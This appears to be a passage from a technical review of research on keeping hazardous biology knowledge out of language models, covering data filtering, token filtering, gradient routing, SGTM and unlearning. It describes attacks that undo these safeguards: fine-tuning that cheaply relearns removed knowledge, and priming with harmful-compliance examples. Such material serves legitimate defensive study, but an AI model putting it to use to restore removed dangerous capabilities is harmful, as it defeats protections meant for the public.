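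The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing the classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless documents were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version without refusals. The prompted Sonnet reached an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model reached 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole corpus would cost too much, so they scanned the corpus with the small model, either alone, alongside the list of names, or followed by the prompted Sonnet.

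They then pretrained models on the filtered corpora and compared what the models had learned. The list of names gave no consistent benefit. When they added the prompted classifier, which had done best in the first comparison, the resulting model answered the harmful questions slightly better than a model trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents, and they chose to filter with the small model alone.

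For a fair comparison, they gave the filtered and unfiltered models equal numbers of training examples. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic's headline figure of a 33% reduction is relative to the model's margin over guessing, which scores 25%:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33.$$

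The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about filtering in a model with strong knowledge of the subject. Filtering at the same threshold did not significantly reduce performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. The researchers left tests of resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

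### Deep Ignorance

A second experiment, also from August 2025, did test that resistance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter had up to three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers in the WMDP biology forget set. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained on a blocklist.
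2. A program searched every document for those terms and flagged any document with two or more. About 92% of pretraining documents passed.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reviewed the flagged documents and returned some of them to the corpus.

The "strong" filter skipped the third step and dropped everything the blocklist flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for annealing, a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more scientific text. The "weak" filter treated pretraining the same way but used the classifier during annealing, removing 4.96% of the documents there. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, even with the classifier reviewing flagged documents in both stages.

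O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the WMDP biology test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models could all answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. They made one version without those 405 questions and another in which the model assigned a probability to each answer separately, without seeing the options together. The table gives accuracy in per cent; guessing scores 25% on the first two tests.

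| Filter | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier review in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the options shown, the weak filter removed half of the margin over guessing, compared with a third in Anthropic's experiment. General ability hardly changed, which supports the claim of no observed loss on unrelated capabilities. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of benign biology because these subjects overlap with WMDP, so the claim does not extend to the most closely related subjects.

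To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous subjects. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly wore off the circuit-breaking protection. The same text left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged, as one would expect if they had never learned the material. The filtered models could still use the material when a prompt supplied it.

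Filtering slows the relearning of hazardous knowledge but does not prevent it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor and costs around $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many. They argue that an attacker's main expense would be collecting good training text, and that genuinely dangerous text would be harder to assemble than the WMDP papers.

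Filtering seems to work less well on dispositions, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests, than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. When the prompt contained examples of harmful compliance, the filtered model scored 0.85 for complying with harmful requests, higher than the unfiltered model's 0.67. The researchers suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not against tendencies that require little knowledge to act on.

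### How much benign text a filter discards

Hazardous and benign knowledge are also entangled in the corpus. *Mark, Don't Erase* argues that the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so keywords cannot separate them. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* contained "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells", all common in harmless medical research. Even the weak filter discarded documents such as a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament.

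Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite this filter as an example of the problem. They write that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has 44% precision at 98% recall, which leads to the removal of over 8% of the training data. The figures are accurate, but they describe the keyword blocklist, not the trained classifier. The precision was also measured on a labelled evaluation set, not on the corpus. On a version of that set without web documents, it was 58%.

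The blocklist removed 8.42% of roughly 410 million pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. If the 44% did hold for the corpus, 56% of the removed documents would be benign, or about 19 million documents (4.7% of the corpus).

The real loss was probably larger. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the corpus, but they say false positives are likely to be common. To train their classifier, they had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it labeled only 8,538 of them (11%) as containing the targeted knowledge. If that share were typical, the filter would have discarded about 31 million benign documents, or 7.5% of the corpus. This estimate is rough because the sample may not be representative and a language model's labels contain errors.

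Some of this loss was avoidable. When the classifier reviewed flagged documents in both stages, the model still scored close to guessing when the options were hidden. But a better classifier cannot solve the whole problem, because some documents contain both hazardous and useful text. A long review of vaccine research might include one paragraph on making a virus spread more easily, so filtering would either remove the vaccine research or leave that paragraph in. A few stray passages can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short quotations in them.

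### Filtering tokens instead of documents

One way to handle mixed documents is to remove only the hazardous words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the adjacent subject to keep. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. To get training labels, they ran a sparse autoencoder on a sample of documents and marked tokens that strongly activated its medical features. They then trained a smaller classifier, which needs less compute, on those labels to scan the corpus.

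When the classifier flags a token, the training program can leave that token out of the loss, so the model reads it but isn't trained to predict it. The program can also replace the token with a placeholder, which hides it from the model but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at a range of filtering thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens produced a lower loss on biology than filtering documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, an unfiltered model would need about one thirtieth of the computation used by a document-filtered model to match its loss on medical text, and one seven-thousandth of that used by a model whose medical tokens they had replaced. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.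 Their biology scores also fell slightly, so even token filtering did some damage to knowledge of a subject close to medicine.

The placeholder method also made refusals easier to teach. After refusal training on medical questions, models trained with this method refused such questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Models trained on filtered documents generalized badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* seems to conflict with these results, since it found that models with more hazardous knowledge were better at choosing what to refuse. But the models in the two experiments had to draw different distinctions. Rathi and Radford think their models only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease,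 so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one medical subject and discuss another.

### Filtering with nearly perfect labels

Training data for protein language models is easy to filter because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. These models learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein, much as a text model predicts words. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008, while the damage to performance on viral proteins grew with model size. Rathi and Radford had found the same trend for text.

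The separation was still incomplete. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, 36% as much as the unfiltered ones did. They must have learned this from non-viral proteins, so even labeling every training example perfectly does not guarantee that filtering will remove a capability. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins also restored the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, cost $47 to $79 in computing time.

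### What developers filter, and for whom

Several large developers have said publicly that they filter pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developer removed sexually explicit and similar material and scrubbed sensitive personal information. It leaves filters for individual harms to future training runs, so it describes no filter for hazardous science. Developers of biological models have been more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

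A filtered model cannot serve both the public and a vaccine laboratory that needs the knowledge that was filtered out. Anthropic can relax the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, but relaxing safeguards on a filtered model would not supply the missing knowledge. Its developer could pretrain a second model on the full corpus, roughly doubling the pretraining cost. Each run in *Deep Ignorance* took more than 15,000 processor-hours for a model far smaller than today's leading systems.

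Fine-tuning the filtered model on the removed text would take less compute. In Maiwald and colleagues' models with 650 million parameters, this restored performance on viral proteins but raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, more than filtering had. A developer would also have to keep two sets of weights and protect one of them. Maiwald and colleagues point to the alternative of confining the dual-use knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. One training run can then produce both a complete model for trusted users and a version without those parameters for everyone else. Researchers working on such methods use filtering as their baseline.

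## Confining knowledge to a removable part of the network during training

Instead of filtering the training data, a developer can train the model on everything, control which parameters learn from the hazardous documents, and delete those parameters after training. The developer then doesn't have to search the finished network for the hazardous knowledge, which existing methods have done poorly. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general technique for this.

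### Gradient routing

Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the network's computations, multiplying derivatives as it goes. Gradient routing adds a factor at each step, and the factor can differ from one training example to the next. Let $v$ be an intermediate value in the network, and let $u$ range over the values that the network computes directly from $v$. The routed derivative of the loss for example $i$ is

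$$\frac{\tilde\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

When every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A factor of 0 blocks the signal along one path. If the developer blocks every path to a weight for a given example, that example does not change the weight. The forward pass stays the same, so the model still uses the whole network to predict the text. A set of these factors is called a mask, and routing a text to certain neurons means choosing a mask that lets only those neurons learn from it.

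In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one entry of the vector that passes between the layers of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that entry, followed by words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", with "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds" ranked lower. The researchers had routed only "California", so routing one word had drawn related words to the same entry.

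They also ran an early test on dangerous knowledge, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and roughly half of the WMDP biology papers. The model routed twenty tokens related to virology, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on held-out WMDP papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so ablation alone damaged the whole model.

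A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of that damage. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on two examples from the WMDP papers to test whether it would relearn the material. Its loss on the papers stayed 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens hardly changed the result (0.17), so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens. Still, a rise of 0.18 means the model gave the correct tokens about 83% of their former probability. This is a modest drop, and fine-tuning on two examples is a weak attack.

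### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025 Shilov and colleagues proposed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Before training, the developer divides the parameters of every layer into a small forget group and a large retain group. Each attention head or MLP neuron belongs to one group, together with its incoming and outgoing weights. The developer also sorts the training data into three sets, each treated differently during training: examples a classifier confidently marks as forget data, examples it confidently marks as retain data, and unlabelled examples.

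| Training example | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole network | Set the retain group's gradients to zero | Forget group |
| Labelled retain | Set the forget group to zero | Ordinary | Retain group |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Ordinary | Both groups |

After training, the developer ablates the forget group by setting all its parameters to zero.

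The model uses what it has learned about English and chemistry to predict the words in a labelled passage about viruses, but training on that passage updates only the forget group. The model has to predict labelled retain examples without the forget group, which prepares the rest of the network for ablation. Training on unlabelled examples proceeds as usual.

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, whereas SGTM masks the gradients of parameters. An MLP shows why this matters. Let $h$ be its input, $W_1$ the weights leading into the neurons, $a$ the neurons' activations and $W_2$ the weights leading out. If $\delta$ is the gradient at the MLP's output, backpropagation computes

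$$\nabla_{W_2}\mathcal{L} = \delta\,a^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_{a}\mathcal{L} = W_2^{\top}\delta,$$

and uses $\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$ to calculate the gradient of $W_1$ and to pass the signal on to earlier layers. Masking the activation gradient sets $\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$ to zero at the retain neurons. The weights leading into those neurons then stop learning from the virus passage, but the weights leading out still learn from it, because $\delta a^{\top}$ does not depend on $\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$. The mask also removes part of the signal that earlier layers need, which distorts learning even in the forget group.

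SGTM avoids both problems by computing every gradient normally and discarding the retain group's gradients just before the update. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods on Wikipedia, the model trained with the older method finished with about the same losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached 20% of the way through its training. The older method also left some layers unmasked, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods. A variant of SGTM that left the outgoing weights unmasked retained more general knowledge than full SGTM but had a worse trade-off between retaining and forgetting.

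### How unlabelled examples reach the forget group

Every classifier misses some hazardous text. After filtering, a model learns from the missed documents as it would from any others. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from them may end up in the forget group anyway, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named absorption. They proposed that it happens in three steps:

1. Training on labelled examples creates features in the forget group that are useful for the wider subject.
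2. These features are also active when the model reads unlabelled text on that subject, and they improve its predictions.
3. Because the prediction error is now smaller, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

The third step follows because training changes a network less when it already gives the correct token a high probability.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more knowledge of the forget set than filtering did, but it also reduced performance on the retain set more. They compared it with a design that sent labelled forget stories through one module and all other stories through another. It failed unless every forget story was labelled. This fits the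 proposed explanation, because the forget module was inactive on unlabelled stories and so could not reduce the error on them.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and measured the relative gradient norm

$$\frac{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\|}{\|\theta\|}$$

separately for the forget and retain groups. This is the size of the gradient from one story relative to the size of the parameters it would change. They turned off all masking, so that the model processed every test story as if it were unlabelled. Spanish stories mainly updated the forget group and English stories mainly updated the retain group. The forget group also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

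The evidence for the retain group is weaker. Its updates from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English, even though absorption should leave it little to learn from Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. They took these measurements on a model trained with perfect labels, so the results show that a well-established forget group absorbs updates from unlabelled text, but not how reliably such a group forms when many labels are missing.

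### Measuring leakage

The bilingual stories also allowed Shilov and colleagues to estimate how much unlabelled Spanish the model learned outside the forget group. They knew the language of every story, so they could withhold the labels from a chosen share of the Spanish ones. After training with SGTM, they ablated the forget group and measured the loss on Spanish. They then asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need, in addition to all the English, to reach the same loss. Leakage is the ratio

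$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}.$$

In one run they withheld the labels from 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. The ablated model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

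The remaining network therefore learned as much from about 150 unlabelled tokens as it would from one token in ordinary training. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every token the filter misses.

In the largest of these models, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. If the trend continued, SGTM would tolerate labelling errors better as models grew. Shilov and colleagues expect the opposite for filtering. They cite research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so a filter for a larger model would have to miss a smaller share of the harmful documents.

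Leakage may well be higher in practice, because Spanish and English stories have few words in common, while a virology paper and a medical textbook share much of their vocabulary and subject matter. The measurement may also understate leakage. Ablation can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which inflates the loss even if the model has lost little knowledge. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers correct for this by training one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary, but they left the correction out of the leakage calculation to simplify comparisons between model sizes.

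With the correction in place, SGTM and filtering were compared on the same stories across a full range of classifier errors. SGTM removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering at most settings, but not when the classifier found every Spanish story. Its advantage was largest when the classifier found 40% to 80% of them. SGTM usually had a higher loss on English, so it is most attractive when good labels are hard to get.

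### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia that Wybitul and colleagues later reused, with biology (3.7% of the tokens) as the forget set. In each layer, they assigned one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons to the forget group. These make up about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model, based on the dimensions they report. They marked a random 10% of the other articles as retain data and left the rest unlabelled. They added no labelling errors of their own, because many articles outside the biology category already contain some biology.

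The researchers compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on adjacent subjects, such as medicine and chemistry. All models trained for the same number of steps, so those given filtered data processed more text on other subjects.

The researchers converted the final losses into compute penalties to make them easier to interpret. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve, $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, relating the loss $\ell$ to the computation $C$ used in training. The curve gives the computation $C'$ that ordinary training would need to reach a given model's loss. The penalty is $1 - C'/C$, where $C$ is the computation used for the unfiltered model. A penalty of 95% on biology, for example, means ordinary training would reach the same biology loss with 5% of the computation.

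| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A high penalty is good in the biology column and bad in the other two. The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because other articles replaced the removed ones. Shilov and colleagues report SGTM's general-knowledge penalty as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

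SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. It also kept much more knowledge of adjacent subjects than the strict filter did, as expected of a method that can learn from a medical article without keeping all the biology in it. At any given loss on general or adjacent subjects, its biology loss was higher than that of either filtered model. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead.

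The comparison with the weak filter is less clear-cut. Comparing models at the same retain loss means comparing the finished SGTM model with an earlier, less trained version of the filtered one. Between the finished models, the weak filter did better on everything worth keeping, and SGTM did better only at forgetting. A developer would have to decide whether raising the penalty on biology from 95% to 99% is worth raising the penalty on medicine and neighbouring fields from 7% to 38%. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the filters' high penalties on biology might make filtering look practical here, but they argue that frontier models could learn dangerous capabilities from far fewer missed examples than these small models could.

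Absorption may be partly responsible for the damage to adjacent subjects. An unlabelled article on infectious disease activates features in the forget group, so removing that group also removes some of what the model learned from the article. Wybitul and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their Wikipedia models, where SGTM changed the representations of adjacent articles more than those of other retain articles. Developers have little control over how far absorption extends beyond the labels they choose, and in the California experiment it extended to almonds. Some loss on adjacent subjects is unavoidable, however, since even the weak filter had a 7% penalty, and Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter to have a higher one.

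### Relearning biology

To find out whether SGTM had removed the knowledge or suppressed it, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted how many steps each model took to predict biology as well as the unfiltered model had. Each step included about 260,000 biology tokens.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
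| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The original corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, and the SGTM model needed two thirds as many to catch up. By the relearning test, this is close to removal. The unfiltered model with RMU applied after training needed only a seventh as many tokens as the SGTM model.

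General degradation does not seem to explain why the SGTM model relearns biology slowly. The model did have a higher loss on general knowledge than the filtered models, and a model that is worse at everything might also relearn biology more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general loss was slightly higher than SGTM's. SGTM still took about as many steps to recover as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss stayed above the strictly filtered model's for roughly the first 100 steps.

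The same check revealed a weakness in SGTM. At the start of fine-tuning, the SGTM model's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and the two curves met only later. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially. The rest took as long to recover as knowledge the filtered model had never been trained on.

They also checked whether a few badly predicted words, such as Latin species names, could account for the high biology loss. Losses had risen broadly across tokens, with no large group of extreme values.

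### Two models from one training run

With SGTM, a single training run could in principle produce both a complete model for vetted users and an ablated one for everyone else. This works only if the complete model is good at the subject. In the main Wikipedia experiment it was not, and its penalty on biology was already 85% before ablation. One likely reason is that labelled biology articles could update only 1.7% of the parameters.

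In a preliminary test of a looser arrangement, Shilov and colleagues gave the forget group 256 MLP neurons per layer instead of 64. They also let biology articles update the MLPs' outgoing weights and the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network. The penalty on biology before ablation dropped to 30%, and performance on other subjects was close to that of the unfiltered model. After ablation the penalty was 88%, below the 95% of the weak filter. Letting shared parameters learn from biology made the complete model more useful but left more biology knowledge in it after ablation.

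### Small models and harmless subjects

The SGTM results all come from models with at most 254 million parameters, and the leakage trend from models with at most 64 million. Shilov and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They used a simple transformer and did not test mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the network's modules. Their forget set made up 4% of the training data, but hazardous material probably makes up much less of a real corpus. With fewer labelled examples, the forget group might not become specialized enough to absorb the unlabelled ones.

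Removing Spanish or encyclopedia biology is also an imperfect stand-in for removing weapons knowledge. The models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues relied on loss alone. Average loss cannot show whether a model could still help with a particular experiment, or whether the 38% penalty on adjacent subjects comes from losing stray biology or from losing medical knowledge that a doctor would need. The researchers also expect that an ablated model, like a filtered one, could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt.

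Researchers have begun to address some of these gaps. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models of up to 5 billion parameters. They report that it removed capabilities far better than filtering did when only some of the data had labels.

A harder limit would remain even with large models and perfect labels, because harmful and useful tasks can require the same skills. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may therefore harm others, and claim only that gradient routing could make the trade-off more efficient. This claim depends on whether reducing the overlap inside a network reduces the damage from removal, which Wybitul and colleagues tested with SGTM.

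## A controlled test of whether entanglement causes the damage

Interpretability researchers have long assumed that removing knowledge does more damage when the network shares structure between that knowledge and what it should keep. The evidence for this used to be indirect. Earlier unlearning experiments varied the algorithm or the division of data into forget and retain sets, but not the model. In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues instead used the same data and algorithms on six models that differed in how entangled their knowledge was.

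### What earlier experiments left open

Zhao and colleagues tested unlearning in image classifiers with different forget sets, and found that it was harder when the forget set was more entangled with the retain set. But each forget set contained different images, so other properties of those images could have contributed to the difficulty.

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) makes a causal claim about entanglement by altering prompts. It uses a graph of connected entities to score each prompt's entanglement, then relates the scores to how four language models behave after unlearning. The relationship weakened but persisted under one unlearning algorithm and reversed under another that used gradient ascent. The score also describes a prompt's subject matter, so it does not measure how much structure the network shares between subjects.

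Other researchers changed the algorithm. Sondej and Yang kept updates away from common representations, and *RepSelect* similarly suppresses the directions along which the forget-set gradients vary most. On hazardous biology questions, RepSelect was the only method in its comparison to achieve meaningful unlearning within a fixed limit on damage. In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*, Cheng et al. (2026) first raised the forget loss while protecting loosely related retain examples, then adjusted the updates to limit damage to closely related ones.

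We would expect these successes if sharing causes the damage. But a new algorithm usually differs from the old ones in several ways, and any of those differences might explain why it does less damage to the knowledge the model is meant to keep.

### Six models trained on the same text

Wybitul and colleagues varied entanglement directly using SGTM, the training method that confines what a model learns from labelled text to a small group of parameters. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia articles for 9,689 steps. The models used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps and ordinary training for the rest.

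The researchers divided the parameters and the articles as Shilov and colleagues had done, but did not ablate the biology parameters afterwards. They wanted SGTM to change how the models organized their knowledge, and then removed the biology knowledge with ordinary unlearning methods that used no information about how each model was trained.

The SGTM steps ran as one block at the end of training because of absorption. If they had been scattered throughout training, even a few could have created a group of biology parameters that kept attracting biology knowledge during the ordinary steps, and the models would have differed less.

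The six models are not evenly spaced in how much effective SGTM training they had, though. The learning rate rose for 1,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve, so later steps changed the parameters less. If the rate fell to zero, the last 20% of steps accounted for about 2% of the learning rate summed over training, the last 40% for 12%, and the last 60% for 35%. The 20% model may therefore have had very little effective SGTM training.

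### Checking that the models differ

Wybitul and colleagues compared final-layer activations for 1,024 examples at a time, using the Variance Entanglement Score, MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance. By all three measures, biology moved away from the retain subjects as the share of SGTM steps increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models formed two clusters of three. The learning-rate schedule may partly explain this.

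As a control, the researchers measured the separation between the retain subjects and the adjacent ones, such as medicine and chemistry. SGTM treated these two groups alike, so their separation should have stayed roughly constant. It also grew, but on a logarithmic scale it grew only a quarter to a third as much as the separation between biology and the retain subjects. If a measure of the main separation doubled, the control would rise by roughly 20 to 25%.

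The researchers suspect absorption here as well. SGTM mostly changed the intended relationship, but it also separated biology from the adjacent subjects, by about two thirds as much as from the retain subjects.

### Weight Divergence Regularization and the other two methods

The researchers applied three unlearning methods to every model. One was RMU, which scrambles activations on forget text. Another was weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each forget token's loss by $p^{0.1}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets about half the weight of a token with a probability of 1, so the method focuses somewhat on the tokens the model predicts best.

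The remaining method, Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR), trains the model on retain text while pushing its weights away from their original values $\theta_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDR}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_{i}(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

Here $|\theta|$ is the number of parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. The forget set does not appear in the loss. The model loses its knowledge of biology because moving the weights disrupts everything it knows, and training on retain text restores only the knowledge that text uses. Once the weights have moved, the gradient of the distance term has length $\lambda/\sqrt{|\theta|}$ however far they have gone, so the push never weakens and only the retain loss keeps the model working.

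Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, developed WDR to make unlearning harder to reverse. They worked with image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set. When the forget set consisted of unusual images of aeroplanes, several existing methods lowered accuracy on those images to around 50%, about the same as the retrained model. Fine-tuning on the retain images alone then brought accuracy on the forget set back to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at around 50%.

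The methods that failed this test had moved the weights only a short distance, which suggested moving them further. WDR made recovery much harder, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a robust method should also concentrate its changes on weights that matter for the forget set and avoid those that matter for the retain set. WDR has no term that does this directly.

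### Lower retain cost in the disentangled models

Wybitul and colleagues carried out 480 unlearning runs across the six models, with five random seeds for each setting of each method.

The table compares the most disentangled models with the ordinarily trained one at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4. The unlearning training did not directly protect the adjacent subjects.

| Unlearning method | Retain cost in the most disentangled models | Damage to adjacent subjects |
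|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Lower on average, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the clearest evidence. At every level of forgetting, the ordinary model suffered the most damage to the knowledge it was meant to keep, and the models formed the same two clusters as in the entanglement measurements. If SGTM had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 20 chance that the three models with the most SGTM training would all beat the other three. The same pattern appeared for medicine and chemistry, which is particularly relevant to dual-use knowledge because those subjects are the hardest to protect when biology is the target.

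For WDR, the average damage to retained knowledge followed the expected order, but the differences were small compared with the errors. One possible reason is that WDR disturbs the whole network. If that disturbance causes most of the damage, keeping biology separate can prevent only a small part of it. This is discouraging for anyone who wants lasting removal, since WDR is the only one of the three methods designed to resist relearning.

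The relative improvement under RMU was large, but the damage was very small to begin with. In every model, RMU did about a hundred times less damage to retained knowledge than WDR. The 20% model also broke the pattern by doing about as well under RMU as the models with far more SGTM training, although it fell in the entangled cluster on the activation measures. On adjacent subjects, the RMU curves mostly overlapped. The researchers think the damage was too small to reveal an ordering among the models, so they do not take the overlap as evidence that there is none.

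These figures measure the damage done by making a model worse at predicting biology. The researchers did not run a relearning test, so disentanglement may have reduced the damage from suppressing biology knowledge without reducing the damage from removing it.

### Entanglement or localization?

The design rules out differences in data or algorithm as the explanation, but besides changing entanglement, SGTM localizes biology in a small group of parameters. Gradient ascent might do less damage in such a model because its knowledge of biology overlaps little with its knowledge of other subjects, or because the biology knowledge sits in a few places that a small update can disrupt. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone.

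Earlier work on localization gives some reason to think entanglement is the cause. Lee and colleagues found that confining unlearning to the weights that had learned the forget set worked no better than confining it to a random region. The weights in their target region had already learned from the retain set, so the forget knowledge was localized but probably still entangled.

However, they compared places to edit within one model, rather than comparing a model that stores the knowledge in a few places with one that spreads it out. SGTM may create this difference between models.

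Other results on localization are mixed. Guo and colleagues reduced side effects by editing the layers where a model looks up a fact. *Storage Is Not Strategy* describes a test on 36 synthetic facts in which a score almost perfectly identified where each fact was stored, but that location was the better place to edit for only 17 of them. Localization may therefore matter in some circumstances, and it may still explain at least part of the fourfold difference.

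A further experiment could separately vary how many weights the biology articles update and whether other articles update the same weights. Boglioni and colleagues have shown how to assign text to chosen individual weights in models with up to 7 billion parameters, with little change in general ability. Researchers could use this technique to let biology articles update either 5% or 50% of the weights. In each case, they could train one model in which other articles also update those weights and another in which they do not.

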